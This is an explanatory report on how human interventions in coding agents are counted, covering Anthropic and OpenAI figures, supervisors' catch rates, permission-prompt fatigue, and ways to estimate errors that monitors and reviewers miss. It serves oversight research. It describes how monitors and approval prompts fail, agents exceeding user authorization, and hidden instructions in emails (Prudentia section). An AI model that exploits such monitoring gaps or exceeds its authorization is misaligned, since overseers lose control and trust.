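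## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how often people step in while their coding agents work. They counted different events, in different units and among different people, and both relied heavily on AI models to count them. The figures are still useful because each company can see far more real sessions with its agent than outside researchers can.

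### Anthropic's two sources

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, which customers use to build Anthropic's models into their own software. The company could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it couldn't tell which API requests belonged to the same session, so it analyzed 998,481 API tool calls individually.

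Claude did much of the classification, assessing how complex a task was, whether Claude Code had succeeded, why a person had interrupted, and whether a person was involved in a tool call. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, but the staff checked some classifications against internal data. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement in a tool call, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits.

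By that measure, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says the likely reasons for the drop are that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who leave the agent alone more. Neither percentage is an intervention rate, since a person can take part in a conversation without changing or stopping anything the agent does.

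### Longer turns and fewer interventions

Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. It suggests that the fall came partly because new users doubled the user base between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from their holidays with more narrowly defined work.

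Turn length is a rough guide to how independently an agent works, because a faster model or an agent that divides the job among subagents can finish the same job in a shorter turn. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, and infers that better models weren't the only cause. That is plausible, but people don't all change their habits on the day a model comes out, so a better model could also lengthen turns gradually.

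Anthropic also argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is in human working time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the contrast is weak evidence of unused autonomy.

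The figure closest to an ordinary intervention rate comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest of four task categories.

The rise in success makes the fall in interventions more convincing, because success should have dropped if staff had become careless and let more mistakes through. But Claude judged whether tasks succeeded, so tasks with mistakes it overlooked would count as successes. The two figures also cover different work, since the doubling in success applies only to the hardest tasks and the number of interventions is an average per session. Interventions may have fallen mostly on easy tasks. The average would also have fallen if staff had started opening a new session for each small job.

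### Why people interrupt and why Claude stops

Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
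| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least 19% of the interruptions had little to do with the quality of Claude's work, because the user had enough help, wanted to do the next step or had changed the requirements. The largest category is harder to interpret because it combines users who supplied a fact Claude could not have known with users who corrected a mistake, and only the mistakes count as agent errors. Another 32% fell outside the five listed reasons. Up to 81% of interruptions could therefore reflect some fault in the agent, but the true share could be far lower.

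Claude's own stops are just as hard to interpret. A request for a missing password reflects how the user set up the project more than how reliable the agent is. When Claude stops to offer a choice between approaches, it may save the user from wasting a lot of time on the wrong one, or it may hand over a decision that a better agent would have made alone.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, can also affect how often Claude asks.

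Training Claude to ask questions more often on hard tasks could also reduce interruptions, because asking may clear up a misunderstanding before anyone has to intervene.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

In the study, more experienced users used auto-approval more often but also interrupted Claude more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. The rise in interruptions is puzzling because people who trust an agent enough to stop approving its actions might be expected to interrupt it less.

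Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. It adds that experienced users may be better at recognizing when the agent needs help.

If auto-approval rose from exactly 20% to 40% of turns and nothing else changed, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns with auto-approval on and 1% with it off. A gap that large is possible, but the permission setting seems unlikely to account for the whole increase. Anthropic could test this by publishing separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approval.

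Experienced users may also interrupt more because, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns could contribute too. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long and they interrupt equally often per minute, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns.

The two ends of the curve also describe different groups of people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the study five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user needed about five sessions a day. The newcomers include people who tried Claude Code a few times and gave up, while the veterans are all heavy users, who may have interrupted often from the beginning. Veterans' later sessions also took place months after they signed up, probably with newer models and a newer version of Claude Code.

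To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and compare their interruptions on similar tasks. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, too few to follow most people from their first session to their 750th.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, and that their interruptions suggest "some form of active monitoring". Each interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. The other 91% of turns are harder to interpret, because a user who watched closely and approved of everything leaves the same record as one who wasn't watching.

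### OpenAI's September figures

In a study published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI examined the use of coding agents in its own research organization, which it defines broadly enough to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The study analyzed tasks rather than turns or sessions, and grouped them by how long they would probably have taken a person. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines records and labels them, to judge whether the coding agents had succeeded at what researchers asked.

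Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But agents still needed considerable steering, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. That share is a poor measure of human labor, because a task with one intervention counts the same as one with twenty.

OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This avoids guesswork, but it could raise the reported success rate if agents do worse on the excluded tasks. For example, a task that a researcher quietly abandons may leave no clear result, while one that ends with passing tests is easy to classify.

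The company also dropped data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. That removes the noisiest results, but some that remain could still be imprecise. With 50 independent sessions and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

The "over half" figure is a share of successful tasks, so it can stay the same while an agent improves. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 33 with human help and 27 without, so people helped with 55% of its successes. If a better agent succeeds at 44 with help and 36 without, that share is still 55%. The unassisted completion rate rises from 27% to 36% because it is a share of all 100 tasks.

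### OpenAI's November figures

In its next study, published on November 18, OpenAI reported estimates of unassisted completion. They appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and rose 2.7-fold for the longer ones. The March and October rates can be compared with each other, but OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the September and November studies can't be used together to calculate a trend.

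Outside the 46%, some tasks failed without anyone stepping in and others succeeded with help, so the remaining 54% is not an intervention rate. News coverage has blurred the difference between failing and succeeding with help. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which is the software that runs finished models for users. The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) states instead that agents "fail 75%" of such tasks. If people helped with half of the successful tasks, the overall success rate would be 50%, and agents would have failed at 50% of the tasks rather than 75%.

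The unassisted completion rate can also understate what agents could do alone, because a task no longer counts as unassisted if a researcher steps in to speed up work the agent would eventually have finished. The rate could therefore rise because researchers interrupt less. They may well have had less time to interrupt in October, when agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

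OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. If researchers learn which jobs an agent handles well and do the rest themselves, its unassisted completion rate will rise even if the agent stays the same.

Grouping tasks by human time only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour jobs can differ greatly in difficulty. Between August 1 and October 18, unassisted success ranged from 25% for inference and serving code to 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, according to EconoTimes. In September, OpenAI named monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. If a workload consisted only of these two activities and monitoring rose from a fifth of it to half, the combined success rate would climb from 36% to 52% with no improvement in either activity.

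The 79% also needs careful interpretation, because a monitoring agent may have nothing to report most of the time, and an agent that correctly reports nothing succeeds with little effort. A fairer test would measure how often the agent noticed the problem in runs that did go wrong.

EconoTimes reports that contributions OpenAI classified as safety and alignment work rose 77% from January through September, partly because staff moved into that work after a security incident in July. Researchers therefore had different tasks to delegate in October than in March.

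Users may also have started delegating more ambitious tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Such tasks are too long for either of OpenAI's two groups, but people who delegate a full day's work may also choose harder four-hour tasks.

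A change in delegation could explain part of OpenAI's increase, perhaps a large part. It is a less convincing explanation for all of it, because the rate at least doubled in both groups and researchers would have had to become much more selective about what they delegated while giving agents far more to do. OpenAI could show how much of the increase remains by publishing results for a fixed set of activities within each group.

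### Oversight of agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how computing power is allocated, and how well Anthropic can oversee the agents on its systems by monitoring their actions and intervening in them.

Measures of oversight can count events other than human interventions, such as actions that software blocks automatically. A rate of blocks per action would look tiny beside 3.3 human interventions per session, partly because a session can contain many actions. For example, if software blocked one action in 10,000 and sessions averaged 100 actions, it would block one action in every 100 sessions, while people would intervene about 330 times in those sessions.

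Controls of this kind also catch different problems than people do. They can stop an agent from using a forbidden tool or sending data somewhere it shouldn't go, but they usually don't detect that it has misunderstood the request. A person is more likely to step in over a misunderstanding, even if it poses no danger.

A low rate of blocking can mean either that the agent rarely attempts anything forbidden or that the filter misses most attempts. To find out which, a developer would have to check a sample of the actions that the filter allowed, or plant some forbidden actions and measure how many the filter caught.

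A monitor may flag a transcript, the record of an agent's session, for a person to review. This review leads to an intervention only if the reviewer halts the agent or has its work repaired, and the reviewer may read the transcript after the agent has finished, when it's too late to stop anything. The number of reviews also depends on staffing. If a monitor flags 1,000 transcripts and the staff have time to read 50, the count will be 50 regardless of how many sessions had problems.

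Anthropic also estimates in its September disclosure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This share also differs from an intervention rate, because Claude can lead a task in which people step in several times.

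### Which figures can be compared

The table shows what each company counted, and who or what made the classification:

| Study | Event | Unit | Population | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Interruption | Turn | Claude Code users who joined after September 19, 2025 | Usage data, with reasons sorted by Claude |
| Anthropic, February | Intervention | Session | Anthropic staff | Claude, for difficulty and success |
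| Anthropic, February | Human involvement | Tool call | API customers | Claude |
| OpenAI, September | At least one intervention | Successful task | OpenAI research staff | Agentic classifier |
| OpenAI, November | Success without intervention | Delegated task | OpenAI research staff | OpenAI's updated method |

| Anthropic, September | Work led by Claude | Human working time | Anthropic's AI research and development | Partly Claude |

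Comparisons within a row are the safest. OpenAI used the same measure in March and October, so the main doubt is whether the tasks changed. The same is true of the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions at Anthropic, though the length of sessions is also uncertain.

Comparing rows can be misleading when one rate is per turn and another is per task. Claude Code's experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, while people intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A long task can take many turns. If users have a 9% chance of interrupting each turn, independently of the others, a task of eight turns has a 53% chance of at least one interruption, so the two figures could describe agents that need the same amount of help.

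Anthropic's average of 3.3 interventions per session can't be converted into an unassisted completion rate. Every session might have had about three interventions, with no session finishing unaided, or two thirds of the sessions might have had none and the rest about ten each.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% aren't comparable either. The 46% is a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while the 26% is a share of all research and development, including work that nobody gave to an agent. A company that delegated only a few well-chosen tasks could have a high unassisted completion rate even if AI led very little of its work.

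Anthropic and OpenAI studied different agents and used different units, so the direction of their trends is easier to compare than their numbers. Anthropic's staff intervened less per session as success on hard tasks rose, and OpenAI's researchers saw more tasks succeed without help. Because their methods differed, a quirk in one is unlikely to explain both results. But both companies studied employees who were learning to use the agents while the agents improved, so some of the apparent progress in the agents may come from employees getting better at using them.

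## How the supervisor changes the rate

When a company's intervention rate falls, its agents may be making fewer errors, or its staff may be noticing fewer of them. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

observed interventions = errors × catch rate + unnecessary interventions

The catch rate is the share of an agent's errors that the supervisor notices and acts on. An intervention is unnecessary if the agent had done nothing wrong. The formula leaves out routine approvals and changes of mind, and it assumes each caught error leads to one intervention.

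Suppose two agents each work for 100 hours at the same kind of job, under different supervisors:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Errors caught | 9 | 8 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 1 | 1 |
| Observed interventions | 10 | 9 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 12 |

Agent B has the lower intervention rate, although it makes twice as many errors as agent A and its supervisor misses 12 of them, compared with 1 for A. If A's supervisor relaxed, like the safety driver in the earlier example, and the catch rate dropped to 0.4, A's interventions would fall from 10 to 5 with no change in the agent.

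### How often people catch errors

People miss many errors even when they are trying to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the researchers' checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

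Idleness explains few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required minimum, but it was often the wrong kind. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. They didn't recognize what it meant in five of those, and recognized the defect but failed to fix it in four more. (They fixed two other defects without such evidence.)

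Asking supervisors how confident they are cannot replace measuring the catch rate. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed in defective code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A person's share of the catches can be even smaller when agents also check one another. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray facility in which the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agent errors that the team found. The human's share of all agent errors was probably lower, since the team may have missed some. But the human often caught problems that took scientific judgment or a look at the graphs, while the agents found problems in code and logs.

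### What moves the catch rate

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness needed to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. According to a summary in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the word "misuse" in 1997 for trusting automation too much, and described the conditions that make people complacent.

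A supervisor's attention can fade within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

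The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and developers would probably be more careful with their own systems. Some of the decline may also come from people who click through quickly, since they see more prompts and are more likely to reach 50. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to argue for making automatic approval the default. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of obvious dangers, so real developers could catch several times as many and still miss a lot.

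Trust may build up quickly after an agent does something right. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction fits the concern that safety drivers may relax as a car improves.

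Programming skill helped more than experience with agents. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. People who had used agents more did no better, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 36. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, but practice with an agent doesn't necessarily make someone better at spotting its mistakes.

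Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the defect, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped the others catch it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did report sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. They also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

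The evidence on watching several AI agents at once is thinner. In the drone experiment described earlier, operators took minutes to notice that a drone needed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company ran three web tasks at once with an agent called Magentic-UI. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 gave a wrong result. One participant, ordering food, believed a log that listed three added items when the agent had added only two. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so we can't tell how much multitasking contributed to the errors.

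Making an agent's work easier to see doesn't necessarily raise the catch rate either. In a later experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 other employees eight finished answers each, half of them wrong. For some answers, participants used an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. When they identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with this interface and 271 with the ordinary one.

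Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new interface also made participants more confident when they missed an error, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A row of green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured them.

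Watching an agent can also make supervisors pay less attention to things the agent ignores. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs. They did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. With the agent, they were more likely to avoid harmful preselected settings (80%, compared with 33% alone). But they were less likely to avoid creating an account that the site falsely implied they needed (25%, compared with 40%). Each percentage is based on about 11 people. Judging from interviews, participants seemed to have narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen.

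### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Its August 2026 figure was 97%. Rates this high could mean that people aren't reading the prompts, or that the agent is excellent and nearly everything it asks to do deserves approval.

The acceptance rate can differ little between a user who catches every request they should refuse and one who misses most of them. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 prompts ask for something the user should refuse. A careful user who refuses all 20 accepts 98% of the prompts. A careless user who refuses only 3 of the 20 catches 15% of the bad requests and accepts 99.7% of the prompts, a difference of 1.7 percentage points in the acceptance rate.

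The prompts may also be badly chosen. If the software asks before every test and file edit, the right answer is almost always yes, and users learn to give it. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's August article. The same users evidently push back when the question is worth their attention. The comparison is loose, though, because users may reject a plan just to ask for a different one.

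Many approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The paper attributes 31 of the 290 reports it analyzed partly to prompts like this, and 80 partly to users having approved everything in advance.

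The planted-command study is the best evidence that inattention is a large part of the explanation, since 86% of testers approved something they should clearly have refused. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) supports this with a survey of 16 participants, of whom only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

Permanently allowing a command also distorts the acceptance rate, because later approvals of that command aren't counted and doubtful requests make up a larger share of the rest. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. We therefore can't tell from the rise from 93% to 97% whether users became less attentive.

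A supervisor who answers each prompt carefully can still miss a danger that comes from the sequence as a whole. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* points out that a record could show 47 approvals without showing where they were leading.

### Do agents weaken the oversight they rely on?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a person in charge of an agent often gives only the appearance of supervision. They base this partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents performed ordinary research tasks.

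One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the mistake only by reviewing how the agent had done the analysis. A supervisor who looked only at the answer would have had no reason to intervene.

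The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that is easy to overlook. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame of video, but the program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh conclude that people need to understand an agent, see what it is doing and have real control over it before they can intervene usefully. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Reading everything the agents write is impractical. In one study they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax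 and the rare failures are harder to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate a task stop practicing the skills they need to judge it. As those skills fade, people rely on shortcuts, such as accepting an explanation because it reads well. They then miss more errors, just as the agent takes on work where errors matter more.

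Some evidence for shortcuts comes from interviews with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, an assumption that would leave Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects undetected.

The fieldwork and interviews show that these failures happen, but not how often they happen or whether supervisors get worse over months of using agents. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

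Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the objection some support. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the increase, but the result suggests that people can improve quickly when they learn what they missed, which may not happen in ordinary work.

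**Selective monitoring.** Another reply is that people fail at oversight because they have too much to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer with limited time may catch no more problems by reviewing every action than by concentrating on a few. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitors that halt an agent or call a person, with stricter monitoring for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse.

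Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer has one hour to check them. Reviewing all of them leaves 3.6 seconds for each, and the reviewer might catch 3 of the harmful ones. If a filter instead selects 100 actions, including 16 of the harmful ones, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each and might catch 10. The number of useful interventions rises from 3 to 10, so better oversight makes the agent's intervention rate look worse. The reviewer cannot catch the four harmful actions that the filter misses.

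*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that supervisors don't necessarily pay closer attention when they get fewer prompts. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

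| Arrangement | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model selects the actions to approve | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven of those actions to the user for approval, so people in the first two groups judged the same ones. The second group saw far fewer prompts but did not block more of these actions, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance. The third group did worst because people mostly wrote rules telling the assistant to ask, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when it asked.

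Yan's participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so they had little time to become tired. Selective monitoring should help most in long sessions, which the experiment didn't test. Some participants may also have been happy with the extra actions. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% accepted a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. But the company had earlier found that its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. In each of those cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had later flagged it, so the miss rate could be higher for errors that nobody noticed.

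Mitchell and colleagues also favor saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, but they doubt that this is enough without breaks, training and regular practice at doing the work unaided.

### Separating the agent from the supervisor

An evaluator can measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors in the agent's work. Suppose agent B's supervisor, who caught 8 real errors, also catches 8 of 20 planted ones. The catch rate is then 40%, so the agent probably made about 8/0.4 = 20 real errors. But with only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 19% to 64%, which gives a range of about 13 to 42 real errors.

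This method assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the evaluator's choice of errors can largely determine the result. The method also assumes that supervisors don't become more alert because they expect a test. The planted errors must also be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so the planted command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

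*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends routinely planting errors and tracking how many of them reviewers catch and how heavy the reviewers' workload is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining. They warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.

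A second person can recheck a random sample of the work after the supervisor has finished. If this reviewer examines 25 of agent B's 100 hours and finds 3 errors the supervisor missed, the estimate for all 100 hours is 12. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 35, so rare errors require a much larger sample. Unlike planting errors, this method can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

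The estimate assumes that the second reviewer finds every error in the sample. If the reviewer finds only half of them, the estimate will be half the true number. A reviewer who checks only final answers would have missed the fruit-fly mistake. Reviewers also have to agree on what an error is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), several people judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

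A company can give all supervisors the same fixed rules for when to intervene, such as whenever an agent edits a file outside a named folder. This makes their counts easier to compare and reduces interventions made out of nervousness. This approach depends on supervisors noticing when a rule applies and following it, and on the rules covering the errors that matter. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do, which the folder rule wouldn't catch.

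**Rotating supervisors among agents.** If each supervisor spends equal time with each agent, a strict supervisor affects both agents' rates. Suppose agents A and B each spend 50 hours with the supervisor who catches 90% of errors and 50 hours with the one who catches 40%. The supervisors will catch about 6.5 of A's 10 errors and 13 of B's 20. Leaving aside unnecessary interventions, B's rate is now twice A's, which matches the ratio of their errors.

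Rotation assumes that the agents do similar work and that each supervisor is equally good at catching both agents' errors. The second assumption could fail if one agent explains its mistakes more persuasively. The order in which supervisors see the agents should also vary, because a failure by one agent may make a supervisor more suspicious of the next. Even when rotation works, it shows only which agent makes more errors, not how many errors the supervisors missed. If both supervisors caught half as many errors, B's rate would still be twice A's.

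**Capture-recapture.** Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for errors. Suppose two reviewers check the same work separately and find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, there are about 20:

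total errors = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. The calculation assumes that they worked independently, reported only real errors, and could tell when they had found the same one. It also assumes that all errors were equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

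Anthropic planted 1,053 commands, so the method can be tested against a known total. The testers caught 143 and the automated check caught 937, including 137 that the testers also caught. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978, which is only 7% too low. But it implies that both missed about 35 commands, when they actually missed 110.

The estimate can be too high if the reviewers have different strengths. In the X-ray experiments, the human tended to notice implausible results while the agents found faults in code and logs. A small overlap between their findings might mean only that they were looking for different things.

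## What happens when agents are built to need fewer interventions

Developers try to build agents that need less help, but a falling intervention rate does not always mean they have succeeded. The rate can fall because the agent has improved and makes fewer errors or fewer needless requests. It can also fall without any improvement, because people give the agent easier tasks or because needed interventions no longer happen.

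Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a month and needs 40 interventions. Four different changes could each bring that down to 32:

| Change | Errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless requests | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Fewer errors | 15 | 12 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| Fewer needless requests | 25 | 20 | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Easier tasks | 15 | 12 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
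| Needed interventions stop | 25 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 32 |

Fewer errors and easier tasks produce the same intervention numbers, so only a record of the tasks can distinguish them. When people stop making needed interventions, the agent makes as many errors as before, but people miss 13 of them instead of 5. An intervention log doesn't record the errors they miss.

### Prudentia: planning around security rules

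Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a Microsoft agent, to make fewer needless requests for approval. Many agents ask for approval before every consequential action, partly because an attacker may have hidden instructions in something the agent read, though usually nobody has. Prudentia asks only when text from outside could have influenced the action.

The software labels data as trusted or untrusted to decide when an action needs a person's approval. The user's request is trusted, while emails and web pages that an outsider could have written are untrusted, as is anything the agent derives from them. Once the model has read an untrusted email, the email could influence every later decision, so each later consequential action needs approval. However, the agent can send data without approval if every recipient already has permission to read it. Ordinary program code enforces these rules,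 so the wording of an email can't override them.

Often the agent doesn't need to read the email. To forward a message to a colleague, for example, it only has to identify which message to send. FIDES, the earlier design that Prudentia extends, keeps untrusted text in a variable that the agent can pass to a tool without reading the contents. But the model in FIDES isn't given the security rules, so it may read the text unnecessarily and then need approval for everything that follows.

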